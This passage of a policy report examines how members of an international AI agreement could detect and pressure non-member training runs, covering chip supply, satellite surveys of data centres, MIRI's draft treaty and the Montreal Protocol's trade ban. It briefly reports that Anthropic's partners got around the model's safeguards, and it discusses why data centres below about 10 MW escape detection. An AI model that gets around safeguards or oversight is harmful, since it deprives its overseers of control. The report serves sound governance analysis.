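Conditions on future sales don't affect chips that a company already owns. Belfield responds that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon goes out of date. That holds for a company that wants to stay at the frontier. He estimates that a leading run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take the 100,000-chip test cluster about 160 years. But that cluster can still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a month, however old it gets. So the threat to withhold new chips, though strong against a company trying to train the largest models, is weak against one that only wants to pass a fixed reporting threshold.

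China is the main country that might not need American chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time had, on paper, about four-fifths of an H100's speed, so the year's output would have been equivalent to up to 160,000 H100s. That was tiny compared with Nvidia's output, but it was more than one test cluster, and Huawei's production has probably grown since.

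Huxiu reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model entirely on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, without American hardware. The article offers no evidence and doesn't give the size of the run, so it does not prove that Huawei's chips can handle 10^26 FLOP. If the claim is true, though, American conditions on chip exports might already have no effect on a Chinese Run 1.

Chinese companies still seem to want American chips. Tencent probably would not have rented Nvidia chips in Japan if Huawei could supply everything it needed. Most likely, China can make enough chips for some large runs but not for all the computing its companies want. Conditions on sale could therefore still influence those companies' plans, but could not guarantee that every large Chinese run was reported.

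Chinese chips are scarce outside China, but Chinese models are easy to get. According to Huxiu, the company Lindy cut its running costs by about 95 per cent when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4. A company that makes this switch no longer depends on an American developer, but it can still depend on American chips, since Chinese models can run on Nvidia hardware. Washington is therefore likely to keep its influence over foreign data centres longer than its influence over the software they run.

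### What foreign governments learned in June 2026

The United States temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. A further explanation, from the Wilson Center, is that Anthropic's partners had found ways to get around the model's safeguards.

At the G7 summit that month, with Trump and the heads of AI companies present, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that America could turn off the switch overnight. He said this would hurt the AI companies as well as their European customers, according to Huxiu. The economist Alicia García-Herrero, quoted in the same article, thinks Chinese open models have never been more attractive to Europe but says Europe cannot rely on them either. China is considering limits on exports of its best models.

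The Secure Chips Agreement depends on a promise that countries which comply will keep getting chips. A government that has just watched Washington cut off allies along with everyone else may doubt that promise and buy a worse chip that nobody can withhold. The promise would be easier to believe if the criteria were published, countries could fix problems before losing supplies, and several countries instead of one decided when to cut off supplies. These changes would also make it harder for Washington to use chips as leverage in other disputes, which is probably why it would hesitate to agree.

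## Finding unreported data centres from outside

The EU can demand a report from a developer that wants European customers, and the United States can demand one from a cloud provider or a buyer of chips. A company in a non-member country that already has its chips and keeps its model within the country, as in Run 1, may need nothing from the members. But a cluster of 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city and takes a year or more to build, and members can photograph it from orbit without anyone's permission.

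Intelligence agencies presumably look for unreported data centres already, but they don't publish what they find. The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which runs one survey of who owns the world's AI chips and another of the data centres that hold them.

### Tracing chips to their owners

As Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, the group estimates chip sales from manufacturers' earnings, analysts' research and press reports, then uses similar sources to work out who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used the results to ask how much computing power could escape an international agreement. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, whom it counts as one group, and 3.36 million to everyone else. (The paper calls these chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents.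 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents and puts that at a quarter of the world's total.)

The method traced more than three quarters of the total, but it works best on the owners who hide least. Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and they publish detailed accounts.

Most of the untraced chips are probably not secret either. Epoch AI's list of likely owners includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these chips and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound rules out very little, because a million H100-equivalents would make ten of the test clusters, which together could complete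 a 10^26 FLOP run in three days.

Smuggling is a further gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Trade statistics are one way to detect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Members can infer from a discrepancy like that that chips reached a country, but not which building they went to.

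### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI's second survey starts from news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases. Once the researchers have a rough location, they search satellite images of the area. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

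Permits can provide details that photographs can't. Diesel generators pollute, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit for them. The application may give the number and size of the generators, the owner's name and the plans for the whole site. Companies sometimes disclose the rest themselves.

Epoch AI launched the survey in November 2025 with 13 sites, all American (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Koopmanschap and Barten report that the catalogued sites held 15 per cent of the world's chips, but that figure is out of date. By late November 2026 the survey covered 99 sites, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent of global AI computing power (range 30 to 79 per cent). A research group that buys commercial images did this in about a year, so cost should not stop a government from doing the same.

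Coverage is much thinner in China, the country that matters most for Run 1. In September, Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, counted 86 sites, only three of them in China. Fewer permits are public outside the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) add in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that most primary sources are in Chinese, several of the largest landlords have never been publicly listed, and published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, nevertheless tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds, so patient work can find many more than Epoch AI has so far.

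### Estimating what a site can do

Computers turn their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power they draw. Epoch AI uses a simple formula:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated 210 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method failed badly at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size.

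In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Three of the four remaining buildings appeared to be running. Some images showed coloured ghosts left by the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning, and another seemed to show water vapour above a tower.

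Those three buildings have about 170 MW of IT power. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales over time that the buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in all, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days on the central estimate, 80 days on the low one and three weeks on the high one. This uncertainty hardly matters for a reporting agreement, because the site could carry out a reportable run in all three cases.

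Photographs also give early warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing the land in October 2023, 20 months before the first building began operating. A notice under the EU AI Act would come around the start of training at the earliest.

### Why detection weakens below ten megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems for governments: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect solutions to the first two to keep working as the compute threshold falls, because monitors can check each known chip individually and very few companies can make advanced chips. Finding undeclared chips gets harder at lower thresholds because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

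Members can restrict the sale of new chips to a non-member, but they have no monitors inside the country, so mostly they can only try to find the chips there. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that once inspectors find a hidden site, governments will place it under monitoring or dismantle it, but members can do neither on a non-member's territory.

The table combines their estimates for sites of different sizes with training times at 40 per cent use.

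| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 79 years |

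A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it must shed 10 MW of heat. Operators do this with tall arrays of cooling towers or with big chiller plants. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site uses the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container.

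Run 1 uses 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is well within the range visible from outside. But a site with 10,000, at the very limit of that range, could pass the EU's reporting threshold in a month. It would take 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, or about five months if the developer trained in 8-bit precision, as Epoch AI believes most leading developers do. A threshold of 10^24, which some proposals include, would be nearly impossible to check from outside, since a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in 29 days.

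The kind of chip also affects how easy a data centre is to detect. Horinger draws about 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, so 10,000 of them there would use 21 MW. At SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in the survey, the figure is about 0.84 kW, so the same computing power would use 8.4 MW and need less cooling. American export controls on the best chips therefore make Chinese clusters easier to find by satellite, because the clusters are bigger and hotter than they would otherwise be.

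### How firm the ten-megawatt figure is

The limit of 10 MW is based on one open-source project, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on a single analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished capabilities.

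The figure may also be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than searching a whole country for one. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms, each of which someone would have to check. Epoch AI, which has done this kind of search, warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the limit in the paper. It also notes that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling outside, although it expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

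All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre. Concealment lowers the odds of detection at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out hidden sites of that size or smaller.

Other methods depend more on cooperation from the country being watched. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over. Electricity records could reveal a load that stays high day and night, but the local power company would have to hand them over. Even then, an analyst would have to distinguish AI data centres from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

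### From the building to the training run

If members have found the cluster used for Run 1 and know roughly how fast it is, they still don't know whether anyone is training a large model there. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it unlikely that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Infrared images can show that a data centre is in use, but chips give off heat whether they are training a model or answering users' questions.

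AI companies commonly use their computing power both to serve users and for research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work before the final training runs. A company's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many reportable runs it has carried out.

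A photograph of a data centre may not show whether it is used to train models or to run them. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). An outsider who saw the finished site might well take it for a training cluster, but the people who spoke to Bloomberg said that DeepSeek would use the chips to run its models for users and had no current plans to train on them. DeepSeek could later start training there without changing anything visible from outside.

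Members may not even know whom to ask about a data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia with about 108,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the test cluster. The company VNET runs the campus and has said it handles training work. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips, but marks both entries "speculative".

A survey is still useful alongside other information. If a developer in Run 2 reports how much compute it used, members can check whether its known sites could have done the work in the time it gives. If a government says that none of its companies has a cluster large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a few photographs may disprove this. If the government is willing to talk, members can ask about a particular building rather than AI in general.

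*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to six stronger methods. Three of these require access to the chips, through either built-in security features or attached devices. A fourth, interviewing staff, usually requires the host government's cooperation. That leaves national intelligence and whistleblowers. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology and has a better chance of detecting a large run, because more people know about it. But its success also depends on how loyal those people are, and an employee in a non-member country could risk prison by reporting a run that is legal there.

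### Deciding who is responsible

If members learned of a forbidden or unreported run, they would have to decide whom to hold responsible. At a site like Ulanqab, the landlord, the owner of the chips and the developer could be three separate companies, and the government might have backed the run or known nothing about it. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting requirements could help determine who is responsible. A cloud provider knows its customers, and a host government has authority over the data centres on its territory, so either should detect a violation before an international inspector does.

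In Run 3, the provider has a duty to report large runs. If it reported the customer promptly, the customer is to blame. If it did not report a customer that had rented 100,000 chips for a month, the provider was either complicit or careless. Similarly, a government that received the provider's report has a good defence if it passed the report on, but not if it withheld it.

Failure to report a training run is evidence against the provider or government that should have reported it, but not proof. An honest provider can miss a run if the customer has spread it over several companies, and a government with few inspectors may know less than a foreign intelligence agency. The failure also counts as evidence only if a duty to report already existed. In Run 1, neither the company nor its government has promised to tell the members anything, so their silence is not evidence against them, even if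 the members have photographs of the building.

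## A draft treaty with measures against non-members

Members that photograph a large data centre in a country outside their agreement still need a way to act on what they see. The most detailed plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty with notes on each of its fifteen articles.

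The treaty is meant to halt dangerous AI development, and reporting is only one part of it, which is why its measures against non-members go as far as military force. Some of these measures would also work in an agreement limited to reporting, but others would be far out of proportion.

### What members would report and what they would ban

Members would report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it began, and ban any larger run. They would also ban further training of a finished model (post-training) above 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

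The report would include all the training code and data as well as the estimated FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing. This is much more than a notice of who is training, where and at what size. All four test runs are about a hundred times over the ban's limit, so a member's company could not legally carry them out even if it reported them.

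Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from three other, less strict drafts: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Draft | Reporting or licensing above | Ban above | A run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 | Banned |
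| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | Needs a licence |

Miotti and Aguirre also propose limits on processing speed. The test cluster's peak of 10^20 FLOP per second equals Aguirre's limit and is ten times Miotti's, so Miotti's draft would probably rule out the test runs anyway.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the low thresholds. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence, so the group would rather stop far too early than slightly too late. It also assumed that a treaty would take one or two years to enter into force, during which better methods would keep making a 10^24 FLOP run more capable. But a run of that size costs only about a million dollars, so many companies and universities could break the limit, including those in countries that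 had never joined.

### The limit of sixteen chips

To enforce the ban, members would register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Members would have 120 days to find and move these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the threshold by accident, but a well-funded university laboratory might.

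The limit follows from how long a small cluster would need to reach the ban. At 50 per cent use:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit training, which doubles the speed. Either way, someone with the largest unregistered cluster would have to run it for a very long time and might attract attention before finishing.

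One objection is that the 16-chip limit is much too low and could be raised to 64. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and did not cause a catastrophe, and 16 chips would need about 2,000 years to repeat it. Even if better methods cut the requirement tenfold, 64 chips would still need 50 years. The reply is that the limit helps enforce the ban at 10^24 FLOP, which 64 chips could reach in a year. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the ban. The chip limit will seem absurdly strict to anyone who thinks 10^24 FLOP is far below the dangerous level, but fairly reasonable to anyone who accepts the ban.

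The limit would be hard to enforce in practice. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably. A developer could also link a hundred of them over a network and reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. The draft forbids members from allowing this and restricts research on such distributed training, but neither rule binds non-members.

### The harm MIRI expects from non-members

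In a separate post about non-member countries, MIRI begins with the danger that one of them builds a superintelligence. It then lists several less dramatic ways they could weaken the agreement.

Watching non-members costs money. The cost per member is highest at the start, when there are few members and many countries to watch, and smaller states may stay out to avoid it. Members could also cheat by moving forbidden research to a non-member. Researchers could emigrate to non-members, and because few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful of departures could matter. Companies outside the agreement could undercut companies inside it, so companies in countries that haven't joined would lobby their governments against joining. If a non-member seemed close to success and members doubted that they could stop it, they might abandon the treaty and join the race.

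Most of these problems would be milder under an agreement that required only reports, because filing a notice is too small a burden to drive researchers abroad or give foreign rivals much of an advantage. But monitoring would still cost money, and a member's company could still hide a run in a foreign subsidiary.

### Computing for joiners, and no chips for the rest

MIRI's main inducement is computing power. Members could own and even make AI chips, as long as inspectors could verify their use. The post also suggests letting countries that join use the founders' clusters for socially useful applications, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. This could attract a country that can't afford its own data centre, but such a country was not going to carry out Run 1 anyway. A country that already has a large cluster gains much less.

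Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out. Members would also need authorisation to sell those countries other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in ordinary smartphones. American export controls, by contrast, have concentrated on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Phone makers and their customers would bear much of the cost of the restriction on other chips, which the draft could probably drop without helping anyone train a large model.

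The treaty text would not stop a non-member's company from renting chips in a member's data centre. A ban is unnecessary because inspectors would already be checking how members' chips were used, so they would discover Run 3 and stop it. The notes mention banning all remote access, and even access to finished AI models over the internet, as a possible further step. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the treaty is the only one they list as restricting cloud access for non-members. Monitoring seems better than a ban, since refused customers can rent elsewhere.

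The post also proposes import bans on AI services from non-members, which the treaty does not include. These bans would protect members' companies from cheaper competitors and deprive the company in Run 2 of its foreign subscribers. They would do little about open weights, which anyone can copy, and nothing about Run 1. Businesses in member countries would also lose access to products they wanted.

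### Duties that follow people and companies abroad

The draft addresses relocated research by barring members from assisting prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing or supplying equipment. Scher and colleagues want this ban to cover a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its own part of the work.

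This rule fits Run 4 well. A parent company that funds and supervises a subsidiary's training run is assisting the run, so the parent's home government can punish the parent without sending an inspector abroad. The rule also covers a bank that lends the money or an engineer who advises by video call, while a rule about subsidiaries would not.

MIRI would apply the same principle to individuals, so a citizen of a member country who emigrated to continue forbidden research would risk arrest. Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of the key researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and quote the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget for a frontier model. Governments would interview researchers, track their job changes and pay some to do safer work. The precedent for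 paying them is a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs.

Restrictions based on nationality are hard to enforce on researchers who move between countries for work. A Brazilian who trained in California and then went home would not be bound by US restrictions on citizens, and few countries would extradite someone for research that was legal there. The bans on teaching and publishing would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Scher and colleagues point out that American courts never decided whether similar secrecy rules for nuclear research violate free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

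### From intelligence to military action

The treaty encourages members to look for dangerous AI projects in non-members, but does not require them to. Scher and colleagues thought a requirement unnecessary, because governments that feared superintelligence would look anyway. Members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They could also demand inspections of one another's sites at 24 hours' notice. A non-member could refuse such an inspection, because a treaty can't bind a country that has not accepted it.

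If members found a prohibited project, they would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, a member could take what the draft calls protective actions. It could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them in a military strike. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, spare civilians where practical, and end once the threat was gone. The member would have to explain publicly what it had attacked and why.

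Members would not have to prove that anyone intended to build a superintelligence, because under the draft's definitions they would assume that intention whenever someone broke the training limits without authorisation. The company in Run 1 would pass 10^24 FLOP about seven hours after starting. From then on, members could treat an ordinary commercial project as a threat to humanity, although they would still have to show that force was proportionate.

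### Would partial membership be enough?

MIRI argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", because members that control chips, factories and cloud access could detect and disrupt projects elsewhere. This is plausible under certain conditions, the first being that both the United States and China are members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules on anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

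Neither the US nor China is close to joining. In September 2026 they agreed only to hold talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump met Xi Jinping in November and said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but China's published account added little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). A few days before that meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that AI could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. Shared concern of this kind could lead the two governments to exchange reports, but letting the other country's inspectors veto training runs would be a much bigger step.

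If China stayed out, the plan would fail, since China has its own chips, data centres and leading developers. A smaller country that already had the test cluster could also break the ban every seven hours without buying another chip. MIRI accepts that countries with many advanced chips have to join, and expects non-members' chips to wear out or become obsolete. That would take years, and, as with Belfield's plan, old chips could still be used for training runs above a fixed threshold.

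The supply of chips also has to remain concentrated. Scher and colleagues say that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. They acknowledge that China is developing its own suppliers. Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips, so a long, public negotiation could weaken the treaty.

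Better algorithms are a threat even if the supply of chips stays concentrated. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median factor of about 10 by one method, but from very few data points. If an ability takes 10^24 FLOP today, it would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or in two years if it fell tenfold. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 FLOP in two weeks.

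Some evidence suggests that countries with few chips would not benefit this quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to two changes that help mainly in large training runs. One was the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and data. If that pattern continues, a non-member with a few hundred chips would gain less from new methods than the averages imply. This supports MIRI's view that such a country would need many years to cancel the members' advantage. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation, and a non-member with a large cluster could still benefit quickly.

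Members would also have to stay in the treaty when a non-member began to catch up. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a case in which NATO members and China have a treaty, and a country outside it acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit. Members would want to be able to leave before that country overtook them. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about that long. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice and makes the departing country give up or disable its large clusters. These terms discourage withdrawal, but a government might not sign a treaty that could leave it defenceless if a non-member got ahead.

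A higher limit would ease some of these problems. Only a few countries could break a ban at 10^27 FLOP, and they would need sites that are hard to hide. At 10^24 FLOP, members would have to worry about almost every country with a decent university. MIRI would answer that a high limit is useless if models below it are already dangerous. That is a fair answer, but it means the draft would be hardest to enforce if models from smaller training runs are dangerous, which is the case that would justify it.

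### Legality and the danger of war

The draft bases protective actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack generally require the attack to be imminent, whereas the draft requires only that someone be developing a superintelligence or about to start. Members could promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but a non-member they bombed would not have agreed to this.

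Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way when they feel threatened. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that governments will use force, but not that it was lawful. They are also poor precedents for acting against a non-member, because Iran had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iraq was under orders from the Security Council, while a country outside the AI treaty would have broken no promise. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the nuclear treaty, all acquired nuclear weapons.

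The Security Council is a sounder legal route, because it can authorise measures against any country. If the United States and China were both members, two of the five governments with a veto would support the treaty. Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution, in which case the draft treaty would let a member act without a resolution.

The more serious objection is that the treaty could start a war. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that it would make war less likely. Governments that understood the danger might attack a rival's project even without a treaty, and the treaty would give them inspections, a way to settle disputes and milder steps to try first. Stating the conditions for force in advance should also deter people from starting such projects. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) adds that some people can't be deterred, because they expect superintelligence to give them unlimited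 wealth or power, so members have to make it impossible to build. It compares the members to the rivals who united against Nazi Germany.

This reply is strongest in the kind of world *The Coalition* describes, where either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Without that fear, the treaty mainly gives governments a new justification for attacking data centres. Satellite images reveal little about what chips are doing, so governments could easily hit the wrong site. The safeguard against abuse is also weak. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would review each strike and decide by consensus, so it seems either country could block a finding against itself. The threat would also not be credible against a nuclear-armed country such as Russia, unless members were prepared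 to risk a catastrophe far worse than an unreported training run.

### What a reporting agreement could use

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once, and an early stage of their plan is close to a reporting agreement. The United States and China would tell each other about major training runs in advance and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries could join later using the same forms. Neither country would have to let inspectors into its data centres or stop training anything, so this stage could begin with far less trust than the full treaty would need.

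Cluster registration would also be useful at this stage, with a much higher limit. With a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, members could set the limit at 1,600 H100-equivalents instead of 16, and an unregistered cluster would still need four years to reach the threshold. That would exempt nearly every university laboratory and leave a list short enough for a small office to check.

The duty on companies is the easiest of the draft treaty's measures against non-members for a reporting agreement to adopt. Each member could require its companies to report large runs that they fund or supervise anywhere in the world, which would cover Run 4. Members would have no reason to restrict teaching, publishing or emigration, because the agreement would not forbid any research. Asylum for whistleblowers would reduce the risk of prison that might keep an employee quiet about Run 1, and members could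 offer it without anyone else's consent.

Shared computing could reward countries whose companies report, and members could make reports a condition of buying or renting chips. Refusing to supply chips at all would remove that incentive. Intelligence sharing would need to be fairer than in MIRI's draft, which gives the United States and China everything the technical body learns but promises other members much less. A government that submits its companies' reports will want to see some of the reports from other countries.

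A reporting agreement should not authorize military force or sabotage. An unreported run may be harmless, and a country that feared an air strike for failing to report would probably hide its data centres better. Trade measures are harder to rule out. The EU already requires developers to report large models as a condition of selling them there, and members could jointly extend that rule without banning a non-member's other AI services.

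## The Montreal Protocol's trade ban and a version for AI

The best-known precedent for trade measures against non-members is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty limits how much of these chemicals members make and use, and bans members from trading them with non-members. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the treaty and every UN member later ratified it.

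Researchers have proposed a similar ban on trade in AI with countries that don't regulate it. Such a ban could pressure the government in Run 1 even if the company sells nothing abroad. But a model is much harder to stop at a border than a cylinder of gas.

### What Article 4 bans

The trade ban is in *Article 4* of the original treaty, as published by the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members from January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. A ban on exports to non-members began in 1993. The original text applied the export ban only to developing-country members, and a later amendment extended it to all members.

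Article 4 also gave members three years to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A year after the list took effect, members that had not objected to it had to stop importing those products from non-members. Members also had five years to decide whether they could restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that experts found such restrictions impracticable, and members never imposed them.

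A country could avoid all these bans without joining the treaty if a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and with Article 4. Complying with Article 4 meant applying the same bans to other non-members. The country also had to submit the same data as members did. A note by the Global Atmosphere Division gives 31 March 1993 as the deadline for non-members to submit that data.

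This exception would suit a reporting agreement well. A government that objects to joining an international body could keep its trade by requiring its companies to report large runs and passing the reports to members. The members would get the information they wanted, and the government could still say it had not joined.

Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's amended text, a country that has not accepted the limits on a newer chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, even if it has accepted the limits on all the others. An AI agreement could use the same rule when lowering its compute threshold, so that one reluctant member could not delay the others.

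### Why nearly every country joined

India at first refused to join, because it planned to make and use more CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined, until staying out made little sense. But from 1990, rich countries also paid developing countries' costs of complying through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

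China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed on the fund and shortly before the export ban began, so either the fund or the ban could explain the timing. Barrett calls the trade restriction the main incentive and says that members never had to impose it because the threat was enough. That may be right, but there is little direct evidence of a threat's effect when nobody carries it out.

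Other researchers put more weight on how easy the problem was. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to the availability of substitutes for CFCs, agreement among scientists, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett also grants that conditions were unusually favourable. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, so they gained a new market when the treaty closed the old one.

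The cheap substitutes probably explain why rich countries wanted a treaty, but they explain less well why countries with growing CFC industries joined instead of taking over the business others were giving up. The trade ban removed much of that opportunity, and the fund made it affordable to forgo.

A reporting agreement would require much less, since filing a notice costs almost nothing compared with replacing a country's refrigerants. But no company would profit from filing notices the way chemical companies profited from selling substitutes. The US and Chinese governments also object more to foreign oversight than to cost, and a fund to cover costs wouldn't change that.

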